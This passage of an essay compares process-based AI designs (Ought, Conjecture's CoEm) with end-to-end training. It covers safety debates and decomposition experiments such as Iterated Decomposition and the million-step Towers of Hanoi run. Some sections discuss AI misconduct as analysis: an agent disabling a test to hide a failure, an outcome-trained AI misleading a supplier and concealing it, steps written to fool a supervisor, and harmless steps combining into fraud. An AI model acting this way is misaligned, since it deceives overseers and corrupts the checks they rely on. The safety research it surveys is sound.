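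Conjecture was also considering new commands. The `reflect` command would have a model review the program's recent steps and comment on them, and `reify` would have it turn those steps into a reusable procedure. Conjecture could add such features directly because it controlled the interpreter, the software that runs CTAC code. Leahy and Alfour admitted that the language was far from finished.

The third phase drew on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. Each skill performs a task such as crafting a chest, and later skills can reuse earlier ones. Voyager therefore stores what it learns in files that a person can read, whereas end-to-end training would have stored it in the network's weights. Leahy and Alfour saw this as a way to extend a system's abilities without making the model more powerful. People could also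 write some of the skills.

They also looked through the skills from one of Voyager's runs and found that the library had become messy. Alongside sensible files such as `craftChest.js` and `mineCoalOre.js`, it contained `catchFiveFishSafely.js`, `mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`. A careful programmer would have written one mining skill with the ore, amount and tool as parameters. Each file may still be readable, but anyone who wants to know what the whole system can do has to read a growing number of near-duplicates, and a bug fixed in one file may survive in the others. The same thing could happen to any process-based system that writes its own steps, so a reviewer could approve every step and still lose track of what the whole system does.

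Leahy and Alfour wanted people to review code before it runs, watch it and pause it while it runs, and study the record afterwards. They also wanted to revive older measures of program complexity, such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. But they presented the untidy library as a problem that the third phase still had to solve. They also warned that a general version of Voyager, with a keyboard, a mouse and an ordinary computer, would by default have no limit on what it might learn or do.

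Some abilities don't fit well into readable code. A writing style is hard to spell out as rules, and some jobs have to run too quickly for a long chain of steps. In the fourth phase, developers would handle these through "deliberate teaching". They would add one piece of knowledge to a model, check how the model had absorbed it and what else had changed, and undo the addition if something went wrong. Leahy and Alfour imagined starting from an "Empty Language Model", which would learn patterns from its training but no facts. Developers would then add only the facts that a particular use required. A coding assistant, for example, wouldn't pick up human psychology from programmers' comments in code. Conjecture couldn't afford to train an empty model, so it studied how to fine-tune existing ones more predictably. Leahy and Alfour called this research highly speculative but reported significant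 progress.

This unfinished phase matters a lot for the original safety claim because Conjecture had promised to limit a system's abilities, which requires knowing what the underlying model can do. Leahy and Alfour conceded that nobody can know everything an existing pretrained model contains, and wrote that reverse-engineering one "seems hopeless". Until deliberate teaching worked from the ground up, builders could limit what their code used a model for, but not be sure what else the model could do.

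The last phase was cognitive emulation itself. Leahy and Alfour gave the example of the proof techniques that mathematicians mostly learn from one another in conversation. They wrote that turning such know-how into something programs could reuse on a large scale would be a major milestone. They said little about how to do this, and their views on what human cognition is and how to achieve it would "have to wait for another day". Almost two years after the proposal, Conjecture had explained its tools in some detail but still hadn't explained how to emulate human reasoning.

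### Objections to the proposal

Several people who replied to the proposal in 2023 asked what Conjecture planned to do. One guessed that it meant explaining more and more of a language model's internal parts until little Magic remained, and doubted that existing results of that kind came close to what the plan needed. Another thought the proposal read like a wish, arguing that if anyone knew how to build human-like systems without Magic, there wouldn't be much of an alignment problem left. Outside critics who reviewed the company later that year noted that it hadn't answered such questions and suggested sharing the details with a few trusted researchers.

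Conjecture had said it was withholding details because of the race between AI developers. One reader couldn't see why anyone would keep a method for controlling AI secret. A plausible reason is that a method for making AI more reliable also makes it more useful, and Conjecture later tried to sell CoEm on that basis. But the secrecy meant that outsiders had to take the plan on trust. The 2024 roadmap partly addressed this by describing tools that people could try.

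Other readers thought Conjecture was too late. One expected dangerous AI within about five years and thought the project would need ten to fifteen. This reader estimated that doing it in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while Conjecture had a small team and perhaps a few million dollars. The reader liked the general approach but wanted a plan for delaying dangerous AI in the meantime. The estimates may be too high for CoEm because they were partly for AI modelled on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture had explicitly ruled out.

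Someone else wrote that the project would have been more appealing seven years earlier. Another reader replied that a second team joined the effort to sequence the human genome nearly seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. But that team caught up by using a different technology, and Conjecture described its own method as slower, so the comparison does little to support the project.

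Another reader argued that CoEm would be harder to build than any other kind of AGI, partly because it resembled approaches that had failed before deep learning. This reader expected some other system to become useful for alignment research first, and to become dangerous soon afterwards. If so, CoEms would arrive too late for the job Conjecture intended for them.

In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, three readers asked whether Conjecture believed that CoEm could compete with approaches that rely on Magic, or whether the plan would work only if governments around the world restricted those approaches. The roadmap came closer to the second answer. Leahy and Alfour wrote that it assumed people would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and they referred to a separate policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, for how that might happen. One person who replied to the proposal thought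 that a human-level limit would be unusually easy to write into law, because the law would only have to forbid AI that can do things nobody could pay an employee to do. Such a law would make CoEm's alignment tax matter much less. Otherwise, the plan offered customers reliability but gave the leading laboratories little reason to change their approach.

Another objection was that CoEm would help nobody unless it succeeded spectacularly. The critic argued that a small group usually contributes by making things that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with its earlier interpretability work. CoEm was instead a complete alternative to what everyone else was doing. A defender replied that people tend to neglect projects with a small chance of a very large benefit, and that most great results come from such projects. That is a fair reason to try, but such a project produces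 little that others can use if it fails. Conjecture later released tools for other developers, though the most finished ones dealt with hosting and convenience, which have little to do with safety.

The safety argument also met resistance. Readers pointed out that computers can copy a human-like mind and run it much faster than a brain. One argued that a single CoEm at human speed offers little that a company can't get by hiring someone, while a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed are a completely different system. Nobody has studied the dynamics of such a system, and Conjecture would have to make all of it safe. This seems to be the most serious objection, because Conjecture's own test supports it: an office that replaced one clerk with a thousand much faster ones would not behave as before. But the plan also called for CoEms to speed up alignment research vastly, which would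 be hard if they worked only at human speed.

Critics also questioned how safe people are. One pointed to companies racing to build AI as evidence that humans don't know how to build safe institutions. Another observed that people are hard to understand, hard to persuade and often unethical. A trained neuroscientist replied that operators would have far more control over a CoEm than over a person, because they could read and edit everything inside it, erase its memory and run it through the same test thousands of times. Much of this criticism doesn't refute Conjecture's own claim, which was only that people know roughly where human minds work acceptably. But that claim applies only to CoEms that think like people, at something like a human pace.

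### What became of the company

Conjecture, a for-profit company, raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Its backers included former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Conjecture spent most of that year on work other than cognitive emulation, including interpretability research and an incubator for new alignment researchers. Several interpretability researchers left after the company turned to cognitive emulation.

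Conjecture's first notable product, in early 2023, was an automatic transcription service called Verbalize. The outside critics found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. Verbalize didn't test CoEm, because a transcription service doesn't need to reason in steps.

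By February 2024 the company had grown from 7 people to 20, and Leahy announced that it was "all in on CoEm". He wrote that most of what Conjecture had tried before hadn't worked. The company had its first ideas for CoEm in the late summer of 2022 but took until February 2024 to become certain of the direction. It was working with its first business customers and wanted a few more.

Ten months later, Leahy and Alfour invited developers to try Tactics and sign up for an early test version. On its undated *Product* page, Conjecture offered to build custom systems for selected businesses and advertised for new partners for Tactics, which it called the foundation of cognitive emulation.

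Conjecture named no customers in these posts or on the product page, and it published no benchmark scores, error rates or comparisons with an end-to-end system. It could have tested the reliability claim fairly easily by giving the same hundred ten-step tasks to a CoEm and an ordinary chatbot and counting the failures. A company that sells reliability has a good reason to publish a favourable result, although customр confidentiality or Conjecture's own secrecy might have prevented it. Conjecture's own account of its products therefore contains no evidence for the claim, and that absence is weak evidence against it.

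In March 2026 Leahy announced in an essay, *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, that the project was coming to an end. The company had lasted about four years. Its closure is stronger evidence against CoEm as a business than as a design, since Conjecture had published no measurement of how well the design worked. Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

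## The case for end-to-end training

Ought and Conjecture both knew they were betting against the recent history of AI. Ought called that history "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", borrowing a phrase from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sceptics of process-based systems argue that these systems will lose to end-to-end ones and, separately, that they wouldn't be much safer even if they won.

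### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay roughly constant, in which case human expertise is one of the few ways to improve a system. But if the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a method still in use after ten years can use 32 times as much for the same money. Search (trying many options and comparing them) and learning gain a lot from that increase, while hand-written rules gain little.

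In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through massive, deep search. Researchers who had spent years building human understanding of chess into their programs were dismayed, and some objected that people don't play that way. Deep Blue relied on computation more than its rivals did, but it still needed enough human work that Conjecture compared CoEm to it.

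Computer Go followed about 20 years later, when search and learning from self-play made earlier attempts to encode human knowledge irrelevant. In computer vision, deep networks replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges or simple three-dimensional shapes. Machine translation also moved from linguists' grammar rules to statistics and then to neural networks.

Speech recognition shows in more detail how this happened. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition. Some entrants built their programs on knowledge of words, the human vocal tract and phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish one word from another. Others used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a series of hidden states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Programs of this kind estimate the probabilities from recordings. To transcribe a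 recording $a$, they look for the sequence of words $w$ that maximises

$$P(a \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Statistical speech recognition programs judged a possible transcript by how likely its words were to produce the recording and how likely anyone was to say them. These programs beat rivals that relied on more built-in knowledge, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate the rest of language processing. Deep learning then used even less built-in knowledge, along with more computation and huge training sets, and recognised speech far better.

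### What hand-made divisions lose

Engineers who divide a task between modules have to decide what each module passes to the next. Suppose one module of a speech recogniser turns sound into phonemes and another turns phonemes into words. Someone says "she gave the dog a pat", but the recording is unclear, and the sound alone favours "bat" over "pat" by 55% to 45%. If the first module has to choose, it passes on a "b", and the second module never finds out how close the decision was. Suppose the rest of the sentence makes "pat" ten times as likely as "bat". A system that combined both kinds of evidence would give "pat" a probability of

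$$\frac{0.45 \times 10}{0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 1} \approx 0.89$$

and get the word right.

An engineer can fix this particular problem by having the first module pass on its probabilities. But a recording also contains the speaker's accent, rhythm and tone, and nobody can list in advance everything a later module might need. End-to-end training uses mistakes in the final transcript to adjust the early parts of the system too, so those parts learn to pass on whatever helps.

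Dividing a task by hand also commits a system to a human way of working. Sutton thought that the contents of minds were too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for game-playing programs, gave an example from his own field in Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). He had long believed that a program for games with several players needed an explicit model of the other players, but came to think that large models develop an understanding of other people's motives without one.

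Sutton's lesson counts more heavily against Conjecture than against Ought. Conjecture wanted programs that play chess for human reasons, which is close to what the losing chess researchers wanted. Ought wanted people to understand each step but didn't mind if a machine carried out a million of them. Its approach could therefore use more computation by growing the tree of small tasks, as long as larger trees kept producing better answers.

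### Models that absorb their scaffolding

Companies that build products on language models face a faster version of the same problem. They surround the model with software, often called scaffolding or a harness. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a harness includes the loop that keeps the model working, its tools, context management and guardrails. Much of this software compensates for the current model's weaknesses, so the next model may not need it. Anthropic advises developers to consider what they can remove as models improve.

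Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, also from 2026, describes a workaround that became outdated with a newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the assumption behind the resets no longer held. In his 2025 interview, Brown also argued against relying too much on scaffolds and on routers, which choose a model for each request.

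People concerned with safety had already argued about this trend in 2023. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, favoured agents made of language-model calls that each solve a task people can understand. He thought AI was moving strongly in that direction, and guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to such agents' performance. But Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted, predicted that laboratories would train agents end to end in complicated environments, and that this would improve performance a lot and move more of the reasoning inside the network.

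Habryka said he knew of no natural task where splitting the work between sub-processes beat a well-written prompt. Another participant offered Voyager, the Minecraft program that Conjecture later studied, as a counterexample. Its designers had removed pieces of its scaffolding one at a time and found that the pieces mattered. Habryka accepted the example but wondered whether the scaffolding was needed because outsiders can't retrain the model and have to write code around it. OpenAI, he suggested, could train the missing ability into the model and would then need much less code.

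Habryka's forecast about training later proved correct with reasoning models, which laboratories trained heavily on final answers. These models also confirmed another of Christiano's predictions, that models would benefit increasingly from writing out their thoughts before answering.

Not everyone who builds agents expects harnesses to fade away. Anthropic itself calls harness design "key to performance at the frontier of agentic coding". In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani argues that the harness accounts for most of the gap between what models can do and what users see. He recommends turning every mistake into a lasting rule. For instance, if an agent disables a test to hide a failure, the developer adds an instruction against it and an automatic check that catches it next time. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Harrison Chase, who co-founded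 the agent-software company LangChain, argues that developers need to manage what information the model receives, even as models get better.

This is good evidence that the software around a model still matters, but weaker evidence for process-based AI. A harness can give one model an entire project and a set of tools without dividing the work into steps that anyone checks. Some parts of a harness are also likely to last longer than others. Developers can drop a fix for a model's poor memory once the model remembers better, but a more capable model doesn't remove their reason for requiring a person's approval before an agent spends money.

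### Where the lesson may not apply

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprinted Sutton's essay and asked which problems it covers. Sutton's examples all have fairly clear measures of success. Chess and Go have winners, and people can label enormous numbers of recordings and photographs. Ought was more interested in open-ended questions, such as whether someone should have a particular medical procedure, for which developers have nothing as convenient to train on.

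Brown also pointed out that chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a program that trains against itself moves toward a strategy that, on average, doesn't lose to any opponent. That guarantee disappears outside these games, and Brown expected the same kind of self-play to produce very strange behaviour in something like mathematics.

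However, developers have made progress on tasks whose results are hard to check. Brown cited Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes a report, as proof that reasoning models can do well where success is hard to measure. This weakens Ought's case on any task where experts can at least judge the finished work, but less so on a 30-year forecast, since a report can persuade its readers today and still turn out to be wrong.

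Sutton's own examples also still involve human design. He noted that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. He also accepted that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. One participant in the 2023 discussion argued that this could give scaffolded systems a head start, because end-to-end training is expensive and for many tasks someone will get a passable scaffolded version working first.

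Before turning to reasoning language models, Brown worked on Cicero, a 2022 program that ranked in the top 10% of human players at Diplomacy, a negotiation game. A separate reasoning system chose Cicero's actions and steered what its language model wrote to other players. Several AI safety researchers told Brown that this design might be a good route to safety, because people could see what the program was trying to do. So a modular system could be both strong and controllable. But Brown later decided that general reasoning techniques were more worth developing than methods specific to one game.

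### The problem that process supervision solves

The argument about safety starts by granting that a process-based system could compete. Byrnes examined Karnofsky's version, with its hours of unwatched thinking between steps. He imagined a company that asks an AI to design a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. Training would go like this:

1. The AI thinks in an isolated environment, with no live internet connection and no contact with people.
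2. It proposes one step in the outside world, such as an email to a supplier.
3. For a small fraction of proposals, the developers pause the AI and judge the proposal before anyone acts on it.
4. They use that judgement to adjust only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous step.

Byrnes agreed that this solves a real problem. An AI trained on results might mislead a supplier slightly, get a better price and receive a higher reward. Further training could then make it bolder and better at hiding what it does. If rewards never depend on what happens in the outside world, training can't reinforce the deception for having worked.

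Byrnes thought a harder problem remained, because each proposal comes from hours of hidden thinking. To produce proposals that score well, the AI has to become good at planning, inventing strategies and predicting its judges. Forecasting a proposal's consequences also helps, since the judges care about them. He therefore expected such an AI to develop some preferences about the future. Those preferences might match the judges' wishes throughout training and then diverge in an unfamiliar situation, when it would be too late to correct them.

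Ought's answer was to keep each component's hidden thinking short. Christiano instead argued that, for a given level of ability, a smaller model working through understandable steps would be easier to oversee and less likely to deceive than a larger model that did more of the work internally. He said he would quickly change his mind if rewarding steps turned out to make deception more likely at the same level of ability. Byrnes's objection doesn't refute this argument, because a system can be safer than its alternatives and still be dangerous.

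### Steps that a supervisor can't judge

Christiano had described a dilemma in an earlier interview. Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. If the supervisors approve the design and wait to see how it works, they're back to judging outcomes. If they refuse, they give up everything the AI could do through reasoning they don't understand.

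Byrnes argued that refusing to train end-to-end would be a severe handicap, even for ordinary work. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That might be exactly the right question, but to reward it reliably, a judge who hadn't worked on the design would have to recognise it as the useful one among perhaps a million similar questions. The judge might need to redo much of the project to be sure.

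Byrnes thought proposals to gather information would be especially difficult. In another of his examples, the AI says it's unsure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses and suggests buying the official safety standard for $225. The judge can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, so training would favour requests that look useful to the judge over requests that fill real gaps in the AI's knowledge. He concluded that for very advanced AI, the alignment tax might be "potentially infinite", meaning the system couldn't do anything significant.

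Christiano's main reply, as with amplification, was to give the judge help, such as reading the AI's justification, listening to a debate about it or consulting AI assistants. Advocates also argue that a system can surpass its judge, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. For example, a reader may know which of two plot ideas is better without being able to think of either. This argument works well for a step whose merits are visible on inspection, but less well for the bolt question, whose value depends on everything the AI has learned during the project.

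More help also requires more resources. In a 2018 exchange, Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom his approach, a much stricter standard than the one Leike later suggested for AI that does alignment research. By 2023 he guessed that rewarding approved steps, instead of only imitating people, would cut the chance of a fatal competitive disadvantage by about 30%. He still thought there was a good chance that this wouldn't be enough and that developers would need new techniques or some careful use of outcomes.

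Byrnes assumed that advanced AI would learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models. He thought process-based training might not make the AI of 2023 less competitive, and could even make it more so, because those systems weren't very good at figuring things out. He also worried that he hadn't looked hard enough for good replies to his argument.

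### Harmless steps, harmful whole

Even a supervisor who understands every step may miss what the steps accomplish together. Suppose one worker lists the people who can reset passwords at a bank, another writes a friendly reminder about an overdue form, and a third works out when the staff are busiest. Each task is harmless on its own, but together they could be preparation for a fraud.

A MIRI researcher pressed this objection in the 2018 exchange, using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who speaks no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent answers in Chinese. The researcher pointed out that this person couldn't use the room to order a meal they liked, because they wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. In the same way, thousands of well-meaning workers might carry out a plan that none of them understood, and their good intentions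 wouldn't affect the plan.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on good parts making a good whole. He thought AI became dangerous because of particular optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever earns the most approval. He planned to keep such a search out of both the weak agents and the way he combined them. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that this would put him "back to square one". He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

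Ought also noted that splitting a task is itself a subtask. A supervisor can therefore check the plan as well as the pieces, and might ask, for example, why the plan calls for a list of staff who can reset passwords. This works if the plan is short enough to read. In a tree with a million workspaces, each supervisor sees only one local division of the work, and the whole plan may not exist in any one place.

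### Steps written to please the supervisor

Supervising written reasoning can also make it less informative. If developers reward steps for looking sound, a model may learn to write acceptable steps while its answer depends on something else. According to a participant in a later online discussion, many people at OpenAI therefore preferred to reward outcomes and avoid training pressure on the process. They gave up some control over the model's reasoning in the hope of seeing how it actually reasoned.

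Some advocates of process supervision acknowledge this danger and propose a compromise. The model would write private, unrewarded notes before each step, then submit the finished step for a supervisor to judge. Another system would monitor the notes for attempts to fool the supervisor. Developers would also reward each step independently of later ones, so the model would have no reason to use one step to set up an easy reward later. The compromise assumes that the model keeps its private notes honest even when it has learned to write something different for the supervisor.

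### Where to spend scarce supervision

One reader of Ought's essay questioned whether checking steps was a good use of people's time. If an expert needs three minutes to judge a step, a 20-step answer takes an hour to check. The expert could spend that hour defining a good result more precisely or testing the system on unusual cases.

The same reader doubted that a complicated modular system would be easier to understand than a trained network. Someone who knows a network's training objective and environment may be able to predict its mistakes better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. Developers can also search automatically for inputs that make a network fail and train it to handle them. Conjecture's story about Oracle's database supports this point about code, though Ought wanted small components partly so that developers could test each one separately.

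Ought replied that better outcome measures still don't fully distinguish "things seem good" from "things are good". An example from the MIRI researcher who criticised Christiano supports this point. Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but those tests won't reveal whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. To rule that out, someone has to look at how the program works or how the AI came to write it. Christiano thought that a more capable overseer with some view of the AI's thinking could catch such additions, but he counted this among the hard problems he still had to solve.

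## What splitting tasks into steps does to accuracy and cost

Sceptics and advocates of process-based AI first disagree about how splitting a long task into short steps affects mistakes. Sceptics point out that each step can introduce a mistake, and advocates reply that it is also a chance to catch one. Whether splitting the task reduces mistakes overall depends mostly on how good the checks are.

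### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance of a fully correct run is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a check after each step catches and fixes half the errors, each step is right 97.5% of the time, and the chance of a fully correct run rises to $0.975^{10}$, or about 78%.

If one model call does each step and another checks it, a ten-step task takes twenty calls instead of ten, plus a few more to redo rejected steps. A developer could instead use twenty calls to run the whole task twice. At least one of the two runs would be fully correct about 84% of the time. This beats checking the steps, but only if someone can recognise a correct final answer. Step checks are therefore most useful when nobody can easily tell whether the result is right, as in the tasks Ought cared about most.

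Correlated errors can raise or lower the chance that a run is fully correct. If one misunderstanding tends to spoil many steps at once, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where either every step fails or none does, a run is fully correct 95% of the time. But when the same model does the work and checks it, the check may miss the mistakes that the model tends to make. If the check misses four in five errors for this reason and fixes half of the rest, the chance of a fully correct run is only about 63%, for the same twenty calls.

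The example is harsher than many real tasks because it assumes that every step matters and that later steps can't correct earlier errors.

### Early experiments, 2021 to 2023

Ought's experiments with human participants didn't settle whether ordinary tasks split well, and researchers at OpenAI still called this an open question in 2021.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so the researchers used a fixed algorithm to cut each book into pieces. The model summarised each piece, then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries of single pieces, which they could do without reading the book. The team estimated that whole-book examples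 would have cost more than 50 times as much each to collect.

The test used 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale of 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received, but the model's average was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual tasks that went into them, because errors accumulated from one step to the next.

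Splitting the task caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through moments that are each too small for a chapter summary. A supervisor who sees only the same passage can't catch mistakes like these.

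Wu and colleagues had no end-to-end model to compare with, because it would have needed a far larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Splitting the task made it possible in 2021, but the experiment couldn't show that splitting was better than doing it end to end.

Ought published its own main test in January 2023. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, improved language-model programs that answer questions about scientific papers. A developer ran a program on papers with known answers, looked through a record of every model call to find the step that had failed, and then rewrote that step or split it further. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, measured on papers the developers had set aside:

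| Task | Elicit's existing program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The existing program already had two steps, picking the most relevant paragraph and then having a model answer from it, so the table mainly compares a longer program with a shorter one. On the placebo task, the team also tried putting the whole paper in the prompt, which gave 30%. That is closer to the comparison a sceptic would want, but the test covered only 20 papers and used an ordinary OpenAI model of the time that had not been trained end to end for the task.

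It is also unclear how much the human-like steps contributed. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, the developers had the model follow their own reasoning by identifying the trial's groups and checking whether any looked like a placebo group. They also had it answer the same question for each paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but nearly all the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph reading. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, though it was almost useless for describing the placebo. On the question about keeping to the treatment, an extra step that removed redundant paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. About half the overall gain on that question came from showing the model examples of good answers, which doesn't require splitting the task.

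Reppert and colleagues cite earlier work in which models got the main question wrong about 40% of the time even when they had answered every sub-question correctly.

Ought's team thought process supervision was still ahead because models were too weak to complete a complex task in one call. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" without better tools for building programs that combine several calls.

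The closest thing to a measurement of the alignment tax came from Anthropic in July 2023. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave one model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and had it reason in three ways. It wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote sub-questions and answers in one continuous text, or answered each sub-question in a separate call that didn't include the original question. With the third method, the model would determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore by finding each band's date in a separate call, then comparing the dates. The model wrote the sub-questions itself after seeing 14 examples that the researchers had prepared.

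The team measured faithfulness as well as accuracy. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. In one test, similar to the one MIRI had in mind for its text adventures, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how much accuracy fell. The suggestion never appeared in the reasoning they looked at.

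| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary chain of thought, or about 30% more wrong answers, but the model relied more on its stated reasoning and was much harder to mislead. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, however, separate calls were more accurate, at about 73% against 65% for ordinary chain of thought.

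The comparison was fair because the same model produced all the answers. But that model, which shared its base with Claude 1.3, is now several generations old. Some of its failures came from writing sub-questions that made no sense on their own, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training in decomposition might produce a method that was more faithful and just as accurate. The 4.2-point figure may therefore not hold for current models.

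### A million steps without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly from Cognizant AI Lab, showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that errors don't have to ruin a long chain of steps. They tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves. Earlier in 2025, other researchers had found that leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and then failed almost completely. The Cognizant system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model.

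Each step worked like this:

1. The program gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results.
3. The program throws the answer away if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers are more often wrong.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

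Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

In the ten-step example, requiring a lead of two votes makes each step right 99.7% of the time and the whole run right about 97% of the time. The run takes about 22 calls on average, hardly more than it takes with the check that catches only half the errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task with a thousand times as many steps needs just a few more votes per step.

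The steps have to be small for this to work, because the program can count two answers as votes for the same thing only if they match, and long answers that contain many decisions rarely match exactly. If each call makes $m$ moves and the chance of getting each move right is $p$, the expected cost includes the factor $1/p^{m-1}$. With a 99% chance of getting each move right and 1,000 moves per call, that factor is about 23,000.

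Voting also needs errors that are mostly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed for that move, the model had read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. If this misreading had been more common than the right answer, extra votes would have made the system more likely to choose the wrong move.

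The result is strong evidence that long chains of steps can succeed, but much weaker evidence for factored cognition. People chose the steps and supplied the two-sentence strategy, and a short computer program can solve the same puzzle. The reasoning models that failed at the puzzle had to write out the whole list of moves themselves. The team accepted that the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can come up with one.

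In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini did choose the steps. It broke multiplication problems into simpler ones, and models voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication also has a well-known way of splitting and a single right answer. Meyerson and colleagues left open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way, or that would take too much computation to split correctly.

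### When the model chooses the steps

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the task. Their program stores a long text outside the model and shows the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces, and uses the results to choose its next step. The system leaves a record of code and calls that people can read, but no person approves the plan.

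The team compared this method with GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, and with coding agents, models that work in a loop and can read files and run code. The amounts in brackets are average costs per question.

| Method | Counting labels in a long list | Comparing all pairs in a list | Questions over 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.0 (text too long) |
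| Claude Code, text in a file | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) | 84.0 ($2.03) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 52.0 | 4.8 | 94.0 |
| Recursive method, no calls on pieces | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 88.0 ($0.44) |
| Recursive method, one level of calls | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| Recursive method, three levels | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) | 92.0 ($0.51) |

Splitting helped most when the answer depended on almost every line of the text. For questions that depended on a few documents out of a thousand, keeping the text outside the model was enough, and an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive method. The largest gain came on a pair-comparison task that the team had adapted from an existing benchmark.

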